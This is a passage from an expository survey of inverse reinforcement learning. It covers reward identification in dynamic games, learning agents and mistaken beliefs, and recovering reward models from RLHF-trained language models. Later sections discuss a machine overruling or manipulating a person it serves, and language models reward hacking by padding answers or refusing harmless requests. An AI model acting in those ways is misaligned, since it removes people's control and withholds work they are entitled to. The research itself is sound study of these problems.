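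For example, suppose each company earns 10 a summer at high fares. A company that cuts its fare would earn 15 that summer, but its rival would respond with a permanent fare war in which each earns 4. With β = 0.9, keeping fares high is worth 100 and cutting them is worth 15 + 0.9 × 40 = 51, so neither company cuts. An observer who assumes Markov policies sees only high fares and supposes that the rival would keep charging them after a cut. To explain why nobody cuts, he must conclude, even with unlimited data, that a cut would earn at most 10 that summer instead of 15.

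### How much variation the observer needs

*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* extends the counting to an observer who doesn't know the payoff of any action. Liu and Lin let one firm's payoff depend freely on the state, its own action and its rivals' actions, and ask what would determine that payoff up to a constant. They assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the private shocks, that shocks are independent across firms, and that the payoff is the same in every environment the observer compares.

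Two kinds of change can help. A change in the transition probabilities exposes potential shaping, as it does for a single agent. A change in the rivals' policies exposes how the payoff depends on their actions. Liu and Lin prove that with M states and B combinations of rival actions, an unrestricted payoff requires at least two sets of transition probabilities and at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{MB-1}{M-1} \right\rceil$$

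rival policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. Well-chosen environments can achieve both minimums together. With two states and one rival who is either in or out, three policies are enough. Neither kind of change can replace the other when the payoff is unrestricted.

Restricting how rivals affect the payoff reduces the number of policies needed. With five rivals who are each either active or inactive, and at least 32 states, an unrestricted payoff requires 33 policies. If each rival has a separate effect that adds to the others, seven are enough. If only the number of active rivals matters, and each lowers the payoff by the same amount, the minimum is three. In these restricted models, a single set of transition probabilities can also be enough, though the observer may then need more rival policies.

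The second theorem concerns the loss of precision when each rival behaves almost the same way in every market. The loss is greater when a payoff depends on two rivals jointly, for example if A loses money only when both are present. Because the rivals' shocks are independent, the observer learns about the joint effect only when both rivals' probabilities change. If their policies vary a tenth as much, the observer needs roughly 10,000 times as much data to measure the joint effect equally well, compared with 100 times for the effect of a single rival. Adding more sets of transition probabilities does not improve this rate.

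Liu and Lin simulated an entry game with one rival and 2,000 markets. When the rival's probability of entry varied by up to 20 percentage points around a baseline, the confidence interval for the rival's best-measured effect on payoffs was at least 0.30 wide. When the probability varied by up to one point, the interval was at least 8.77 wide. The interval for a payoff that doesn't depend on the rival was about 0.11 wide in both cases.

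They also propose a confidence set that allows for errors in the estimated policies and remains valid in large samples even when rivals barely vary. In simulations with 8,000 markets, the 95 percent set contained the true payoffs in 95 to 97.5 percent of trials. With two rivals, conventional intervals covered some effects only about 75 percent of the time. With 500 markets and two rivals, the new set contained the true payoffs in only about three quarters of trials.

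Data on American Airlines and Southwest show how little a rival's behaviour can vary in practice. Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the 2,204 route-quarters that Liu and Lin studied. In their main specification, even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoff had an interval 52.7 units wide, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units on the same scale. Narrowing the interval to that width would take about 35 times as much data. Liu and Lin present this result as a check on the data, not as an estimate of how Southwest affects American.

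### Rewards that preserve strategic behaviour

An observer who only wants to choose well against the same agent may not need to know its true reward. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this weaker aim in a *Stackelberg game*, where a leader commits to a policy and a follower sees it and responds. The leader estimates the follower's reward and picks the policy that would be best if the estimate were right. The estimate is good enough if this policy earns the leader nearly as much as the best policy the leader could pick knowing the follower's true reward.

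For example, a ranger patrols on foot or by car and wants a poacher to go north, where there are few elephants. The poacher may hate meeting cars, but if this lowers his payoff equally in the north and the south, it doesn't affect where he goes, and the ranger can ignore it. The ranger does have to know whether foot patrols make the north more or less attractive.

Watching the poacher's response to one patrol policy may not reveal this. Suppose the ranger has always split his patrols equally, and the poacher has gone north half the time. Two possible rewards could both predict this behaviour, yet if all patrols were on foot, the poacher would go north 88 percent of the time under one and 12 percent under the other. More data from the same policy can't distinguish them. Bergerault and colleagues use a pair of rewards like this to prove that a leader who observes responses to only one policy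 can have a loss that never shrinks, however many responses he sees.

Their algorithm has the leader vary his policy deliberately. Each round, it chooses the policy whose response should reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain, then updates its estimate. After an initial exploration phase, the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of further interactions. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a faster rate in the worst case.

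The guarantee assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that he chooses actions by the logit rule, and that he responds to each policy as it stands, without trying to mislead the leader. The exploration phase can be very long, because the bound on its length grows exponentially with how strongly rewards can influence the follower. The theory covers only games without states, and Bergerault and colleagues leave dynamic games as an open problem.

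In a simulated anti-poaching game, with 50 random runs for each method, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned from players who already knew an equilibrium. The rewards it learned were also useful when the ranger's goals changed.

A reward that preserves strategic behaviour is enough for choosing among the leader policies it covers, as long as the follower keeps the same preferences and options. It isn't enough for calculating how much a new patrol policy would harm the poacher, because that also depends on his dislike of cars. It may also fail to predict whether he would accept a job as a guide, since his choices between north and south don't show how much he values either compared with giving up poaching.

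## Mistaken agents and the learning of human values

The methods described so far assume that agents choose well, apart from shocks that the observer can model. But people also make systematic mistakes. They bid too much when they are losing, misjudge what others will do, and stick with habits that no longer suit them. An observer who treats these mistakes as good choices will infer the wrong reward.

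### Allowing for limited losses

An observer can assume only that the agent's policy is worth at most some amount e less than the best one. Every counterfactual inequality then becomes

$$V(s;\pi,\theta) \;\geq\; V(s;\pi',\theta) - e.$$

Take the machine with two ages and no shocks, with μ = 1 and β = 0.9. The manager keeps new machines and replaces old ones. Comparing her policy with always replacing, starting from a new machine, gives (R − 1)/0.19 ≥ −e. Comparing it with never replacing, starting from an old one, gives (2.9 − R)/0.19 ≥ −e. Together,

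$$1 - 0.19e \;\leq\; R \;\leq\; 2.9 + 0.19e.$$

If R is 2, her total discounted cost starting from a new machine is about 14.7. If she may be wasting up to 1 of that (e = 1), or about 7 percent, the range for R widens only from [1, 2.9] to [0.81, 3.09], so a slightly careless manager still reveals a lot about her costs. Once e exceeds about 5.3, her behaviour no longer rules out a replacement cost of zero.

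The bounds on R depend on whether e limits her total loss or the loss from each decision. If she could gain up to e by changing any single decision, the bounds are 1 − 1.9e and 2.9 + 1.9e. They move ten times as far as when e limits her total loss, because small losses add up over time.

The observer also needs to know the scale of the costs. If both costs were close to zero, no policy could lose much, so any behaviour would satisfy the inequalities. He can fix μ from outside data, as here, or express e as a share of the payoff.

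### Bidders who are still learning

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) applies this idea to advertisers on a search engine. Each search triggers an auction for the advertising positions on the page. An advertiser bids an amount per click, and the observer wants to know how much a click is worth to the advertiser. The usual methods assume that the bids form an equilibrium, which is hard to believe when rivals and search traffic change every day.

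Nekipelov and colleagues assumed only that the bidder did nearly as well as if he had kept the best single bid throughout, given what his rivals bid. The shortfall is his *regret*, and many simple learning algorithms make it small over time. Let ΔP be the extra clicks per auction that a fixed bid b′ would have brought him, and ΔC the extra cost. If his regret is at most ε per auction, the value of a click, v, must satisfy

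$$v\,\Delta P(b') \;\leq\; \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } b'.$$

For example, suppose that over 1,000 auctions a higher bid would have brought 10 more clicks for an extra $20, and a lower bid would have lost 10 clicks and saved $12. With no regret, a click is worth between $1.20 and $2.00 to the bidder. If regret may have been as high as $2 over those auctions, the range widens to between $1.00 and $2.20. The search engine knows the rules and all the bids, so it can calculate how many clicks each alternative bid would have brought and what it would have cost. The calculation keeps the rivals' bids as recorded and assumes that the value of a click, v, stays constant.

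Nekipelov and colleagues studied one week of data from the Bing accounts of nine advertisers who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. For each advertisement, the researchers inferred the value per click that minimised regret as a share of the payoff from the best fixed bid. In a typical account, about 30 percent of the advertisements had almost no regret or negative regret, which is possible because a changing bid can beat every fixed one. The rest had regrets spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 percent, which may mean that the advertisers were still learning how to bid. The average bid was about 60 percent of the inferred value. The researchers could not check the inferred values, because only the advertisers knew what a click was worth to them.

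A laboratory experiment made such a check possible. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) used data from 120 people who bid in simulated advertising auctions in groups of five. The experimenters told some participants their value per click and let the others work it out from their earnings. The values ranged from 21 to 45 coins. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes, and the estimates used data from the second half.

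| Auction | Method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding one's true value is always best | Least regret | 23.4% |
| Bidding one's true value is always best | Average bid | 23.4% |
| The kind search engines commonly use | Least regret | 25.5% |
| The kind search engines commonly use | Best response to rivals' bids | 28.9% |
| The kind search engines commonly use | Full equilibrium | 30.6% |

The regret method therefore did at least as well as its competitors while making weaker assumptions, although only its advantage over the full equilibrium method was statistically significant.

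The errors also varied with the bidder's value. People with the highest value lost less than 6 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50 percent. Nisan and Noti suggest that low-value bidders found it frustrating to settle for the worst positions and kept trying to win. In the second type of auction, the regret method's estimates of the lowest value averaged 137 percent of the true value. More data would not correct this overestimate. An observer who assumed that nobody lost more than 10 percent would also rule out the true value of a typical low-value bidder, who lost far more.

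### Rewards and decision procedures

An observer who doesn't know the size or form of the agent's mistakes has to infer its decision procedure as well as its reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this procedure a *planner*. It takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all the agent's biases.

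They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. For the manager who keeps new machines and replaces old ones, with μ = 1 and R = 2, the observer could choose any of these explanations:

| What she does with her reward | Her reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best policy | Loses 1 or 2 by maintaining a machine, depending on its age, and 2 by replacing it |
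| Picks the worst policy | Gains 1 or 2 by maintaining a machine, depending on its age, and 2 by replacing it |
| Looks only at today's payoff | Gains 1 by doing what she in fact does, and nothing otherwise |
| Follows a fixed habit | Zero, or anything else |

All four produce the same log. An assistant who wanted to help her would do opposite things under the first two.

Observing agents in other environments can remove much of the ambiguity about their rewards if they choose optimally, but it helps less when they may be mistaken. Suppose R is 2.6 and replacements start to fail half the time, so the manager stops replacing old machines. This rules out the last two explanations if the observer assumes that her habit and the reward for each action stay the same. But a manager who picks the worst policy under the opposite reward would also stop. She would behave like the optimal manager in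 every environment, because the worst policy under the opposite reward is the best policy under the original one.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to work out the policy. A short extra piece of program can then turn the policy into a habit with zero reward, or into a short-sighted planner with a reward for doing what the agent does. These odd pairs are therefore nearly as short as the shortest pair that fits.
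2. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds very little to the program. The true pair and its opposite are therefore about equally simple.
3. A pair that people would find reasonable is probably much longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

They prove the first two steps for any programming language in which the necessary operations are short, but only conjecture the third. They support it with examples such as anchoring, where irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive motives from behaviour.

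The result depends on how large a difference "nearly" and "about" allow. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. Simplicity could then still favour the right pair, although in some languages it would favour the wrong one. This does little to rule out the opposite reward, because a program that looks for the largest value is about as long as one that looks for the smallest, and any preference between them would reflect an arbitrary feature of the language. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

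### Assumptions and evidence that can help

A modest assumption about the agent can sometimes rule out a reward that simplicity can't. If the observer knows that the manager dislikes paying bills, he can reject the opposite reward immediately. He could also assume that her mistakes lose her little reward. Under the opposite reward, her policy earns 14.7 starting from a new machine, while always replacing would earn 20, so any limit on her losses below about 5.3 rules out that reward.

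Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a sensible choice or a plausible goal and don't follow from observed behaviour alone. They note that people often agree about each other's motives, and argue that people must therefore share such assumptions. Their result is an argument against inferring values with no assumptions about the person, but it doesn't show that inference with reasonable assumptions must fail.

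A more specific approach is to list possible biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This can distinguish a smoker who wants to quit from one who doesn't, but only if the list includes the person's actual bias.

The observer may also be able to look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. If Alice were a program, the observer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would still have to be sure that the variable labelled "cards" represents the cards, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

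### Mistaken beliefs

An agent with false beliefs can choose sensibly and still do badly. With μ = 1, a manager whose replacements work with probability p should keep her old machines if R is at least 2 + 0.9p, but she can only act on what she believes p to be. If R is 2.6 and she wrongly believes that half of all replacements fail, she keeps them. An observer who knows that replacements always work, and assumes that she knows it too, will mistake her pessimism for a higher cost and conclude that R is at least 2.9.

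In games, an agent's most important beliefs are often about its rivals. This example uses the ferry companies again, in the case where starting up is free and competition lowers A's payoff from 3 to −3. On three groups of islands, B runs in 20, 50 and 80 percent of summers, for reasons that don't affect A directly. The table shows the log odds that A runs.

| A's beliefs about B | B runs 20% | B runs 50% | B runs 80% |
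|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 35%, 50% and 65% | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 20%, 50% and 65% | 1.8 | 0 | −0.9 |

If A's beliefs are correct, its log odds fall by the same amount each time B's probability rises by 30 points. In the last row the falls differ, so the observer can tell that something is wrong. If he also knows that A judges the first two groups of islands correctly, he can use them to calculate that competition lowers A's reward by 6, and then that A believes B runs 65 percent of the time on the third group. In the middle row the falls are equal even though two of the three beliefs are wrong. An observer who assumed those beliefs were correct would divide the total fall of 1.8 by the total rise of 0.6 and conclude that competition lowers A's reward by only 3.

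Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, developed both the test and the correction for dynamic games and applied them to retail chains choosing where to open stores. They assumed that a chain correctly predicts its rival's behaviour near the rival's existing stores, and left its beliefs about more distant places unrestricted. They found significant evidence of mistaken beliefs. As in the ferry example, assuming that all beliefs were correct made competition look much less important than it was.

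### Small errors in the model of behaviour

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer with unlimited data who assumes one model of behaviour when another is true. By one of their standards, an error is harmless if the inferred reward still ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

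They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by potential shaping, by a positive multiple, or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. An error in the model is harmless if it changes the inferred reward only in these ways. For example, assuming the wrong scale for logit shocks is harmless because it multiplies every cost by the same number.

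Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model of the agent's behaviour is wrong. Their distance between two rewards is zero if the rewards rank all policies the same way, and reaches its maximum of one between a reward and its opposite. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

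A wrong discount factor shows how this can happen. Suppose the manager with logit shocks replaces 10 percent of new machines and 40 percent of old ones, and her true discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.90. Without a cost formula or an anchor, he can choose any reward that fits, including one that values having a new machine at −300. The payoffs for each action exactly offset this number at 0.90 but not at 0.89, where every period that leads to a new machine earns a spurious bonus of 0.01 × 300 = 3. Always replacing collects the bonus every period, which is worth about 27 in total. Under the true reward, never replacing is better by about 17, starting from a new machine and ignoring the shocks. Anyone who used the inferred reward with the correct discount factor would therefore rank the two policies in the wrong order.

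This is a worst case, because it depends on the observer choosing a very strange reward. If he uses the cost formula instead, the same mistake changes his estimate of R by only about 0.01. Skalse and Abate's 2024 framework allows for this kind of prior knowledge by limiting the rewards that the observer considers.

Their measure can also overstate an error. A commuter might take the bus on 50.1 percent of days and the train on the rest. If the observer's model is off by 0.2 percentage points, he may infer the opposite preference, which the measure treats as the largest possible error. But the commuter hardly cares which she takes, so following the wrong preference would leave her barely worse off.

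Errors about which options the agent had can be more serious. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that such errors are sometimes catastrophic. If the supplier had no machines in stock, the observer cannot learn anything about the price of replacing an old machine from the manager's decision to keep it. The observer's inequality is false because it compares the manager's policy with one she could not have followed.

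### Assistance games

An AI system that infers what people want usually has to act on the result. If it estimates a single reward and maximises it, any error in the estimate carries over into its actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) instead treats the problem as a game between a person and a machine, now often called an *assistance game*. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as the person acts.

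The program then has a reason to let the person respond before it does anything drastic. Suppose it has to decide whether to replace the manager's old machine. By its estimate, replacing the machine is equally likely to gain her 5 or lose her 1, compared with keeping it. If the program decides alone, it should replace the machine, for an average gain of 2. If it lets her decide and she never makes mistakes, the average gain is 2.5, so consulting her is worth 0.5.

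If she chooses wrongly with probability q, the average gain from letting her decide is

$$2.5(1-q) - 0.5q = 2.5 - 3q.$$

This exceeds 2 only if q is below one sixth. A program that estimates a higher error rate for her would calculate that it does better by overruling her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from them. Assistance games therefore still need a model of human mistakes. If the program overestimates q, it will overrule someone who was right.

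A further danger arises if the machine can influence what the person does. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that a shopper wants useful goods, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that she wants whatever a manipulative advertisement makes her buy. If showing the advertisement would gain 1,000 in the unlikely case and lose 5 in the likely one, it has a positive expected value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as overriding the person's reward, and suggest detecting it by checking whether the machine has put her in a position where she acts against her own interests.

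The game also changes how to interpret the person's behaviour. If the manager knows that a program is learning from her, she may replace a machine just to show it that replacements are worth the money. Her choice is then worth more to her than its direct payoff. An observer who ignores the value of teaching will again infer the wrong costs.

### Asking people to compare outcomes

An observer can also ask people which behaviour they prefer. Rawat and Rust mention an example from Christiano and colleagues (2017) of training a robot to scramble an egg. It isn't clear what reward function would describe the task, but most people can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

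Each answer is a noisy counterfactual inequality. If a person chooses outcome A over outcome B, then r(A) is probably at least r(B). Analysts usually assume the logit rule, under which the log odds of choosing A over B equal r(A) − r(B).

For the machine without shocks, behaviour shows only that R is between 1 and 2.9 when μ is 1. The observer could ask the manager whether she would rather pay for one replacement or maintenance bills of 2.5. If she chooses the replacement and her answer is reliable, R is at most 2.5. If her answers follow the logit rule and R is 2, she will choose the replacement only 62 percent of the time. The observer could then estimate R from a hundred independent answers with a standard error of about 0.2.

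This solves several problems with observed behaviour. The person sees both outcomes, so the observer doesn't have to simulate what would have happened under an alternative policy. He can ask about situations that never came up. If the question describes complete outcomes, the answer doesn't depend on how well the person plans or on what she believes about the future. He can also choose the questions that best separate the rewards he still considers possible.

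But the analyst still chooses the alternatives, and a poor choice can keep him from learning what he wants to know. Suppose he asks people to compare answers from a chatbot, and in every pair the longer answer is the more accurate one. He can't tell from the comparisons whether people value length or accuracy, however many he collects. If the two answers in every pair are the same length, he learns nothing about whether people value length. Adding a constant to the shopkeeper's orders failed for a similar reason.

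People's answers can also be wrong in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research that says the order of the questions can change what people say about their values. People can judge only what they notice, so they may prefer a confident mistake to a cautious correct answer. Someone who always named the worse outcome would give the same answers as someone with the opposite reward, so the observer still has to assume that people mostly say what they prefer.

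### Inferring rewards from language models

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers use such comparisons to train language models. They fit a *reward model*, which scores responses, to people's choices between responses. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the reward model has learned to favour long answers, the language model may start padding its answers, an example of *reward hacking*.

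Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tried to recover the reward from the language model's responses. They compared the model after this training with the version from before it. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the earlier version gives response y to prompt x, and π₁(y|x) the probability after training. If the training worked perfectly, and λ is the weight on the penalty, then

$$R(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_1(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \text{a number that depends only on } x.$$

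For example, suppose training raises the probability that the model refuses a request from 10 to 40 percent, and lowers the probability that it answers from 90 to 60 percent. The log ratios are 1.39 and −0.41, so the reward for refusing exceeds the reward for answering by 1.79λ.

Beigi and colleagues estimated the reward without calculating these probabilities. They gave a neural network five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the earlier version, and trained it to identify the trained model's response. The score it learns to give each response is the estimated reward.

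To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on five existing reward models, so that they knew the true rewards. The inferred and true scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The paper's introduction gives a figure of at least 0.89 in every case, but its table of results doesn't support this. The inferred and true scores agreed on which of two responses was better 84 to 88 percent of the time. The researchers also trained new language models on the inferred rewards. When GPT-4 compared their responses with those of the original trained models, the new models won 46 to 49 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if they were equally good.

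The comparison with known rewards is the stronger evidence because, as with apprenticeship learning, good imitation doesn't confirm the reward. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards can produce the same policy, and say that their method needs only a reward that faithfully explains how training changed the model. Given the formula, the responses determine only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, in units of λ. They don't show whether one prompt offers higher rewards than another, and they provide little information about responses that neither version ever gives. Potential shaping over time doesn't arise because the method treats a whole response as one action.

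The formula also assumes that training found the best policy for the reward. If training stopped early or went through several stages with different rewards, the log ratio still describes how the behaviour changed, but it may not match any single reward model.

Beigi and colleagues then used the inferred reward to look for reward hacking. They split the reward into thousands of simpler features and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to examples of hacked responses. A detector based on these features scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while simpler methods scored between 0.58 and 0.79. Retraining a model with a penalty on the suspect features reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 percent to 8.2 percent.

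This step needed roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked responses, so it may miss kinds of hacking that nobody has thought of. The labels also record a person's judgement that a behaviour is a fault, which can't be inferred from the behaviour alone. For example, a model that pads its answers may be following its inferred reward perfectly.
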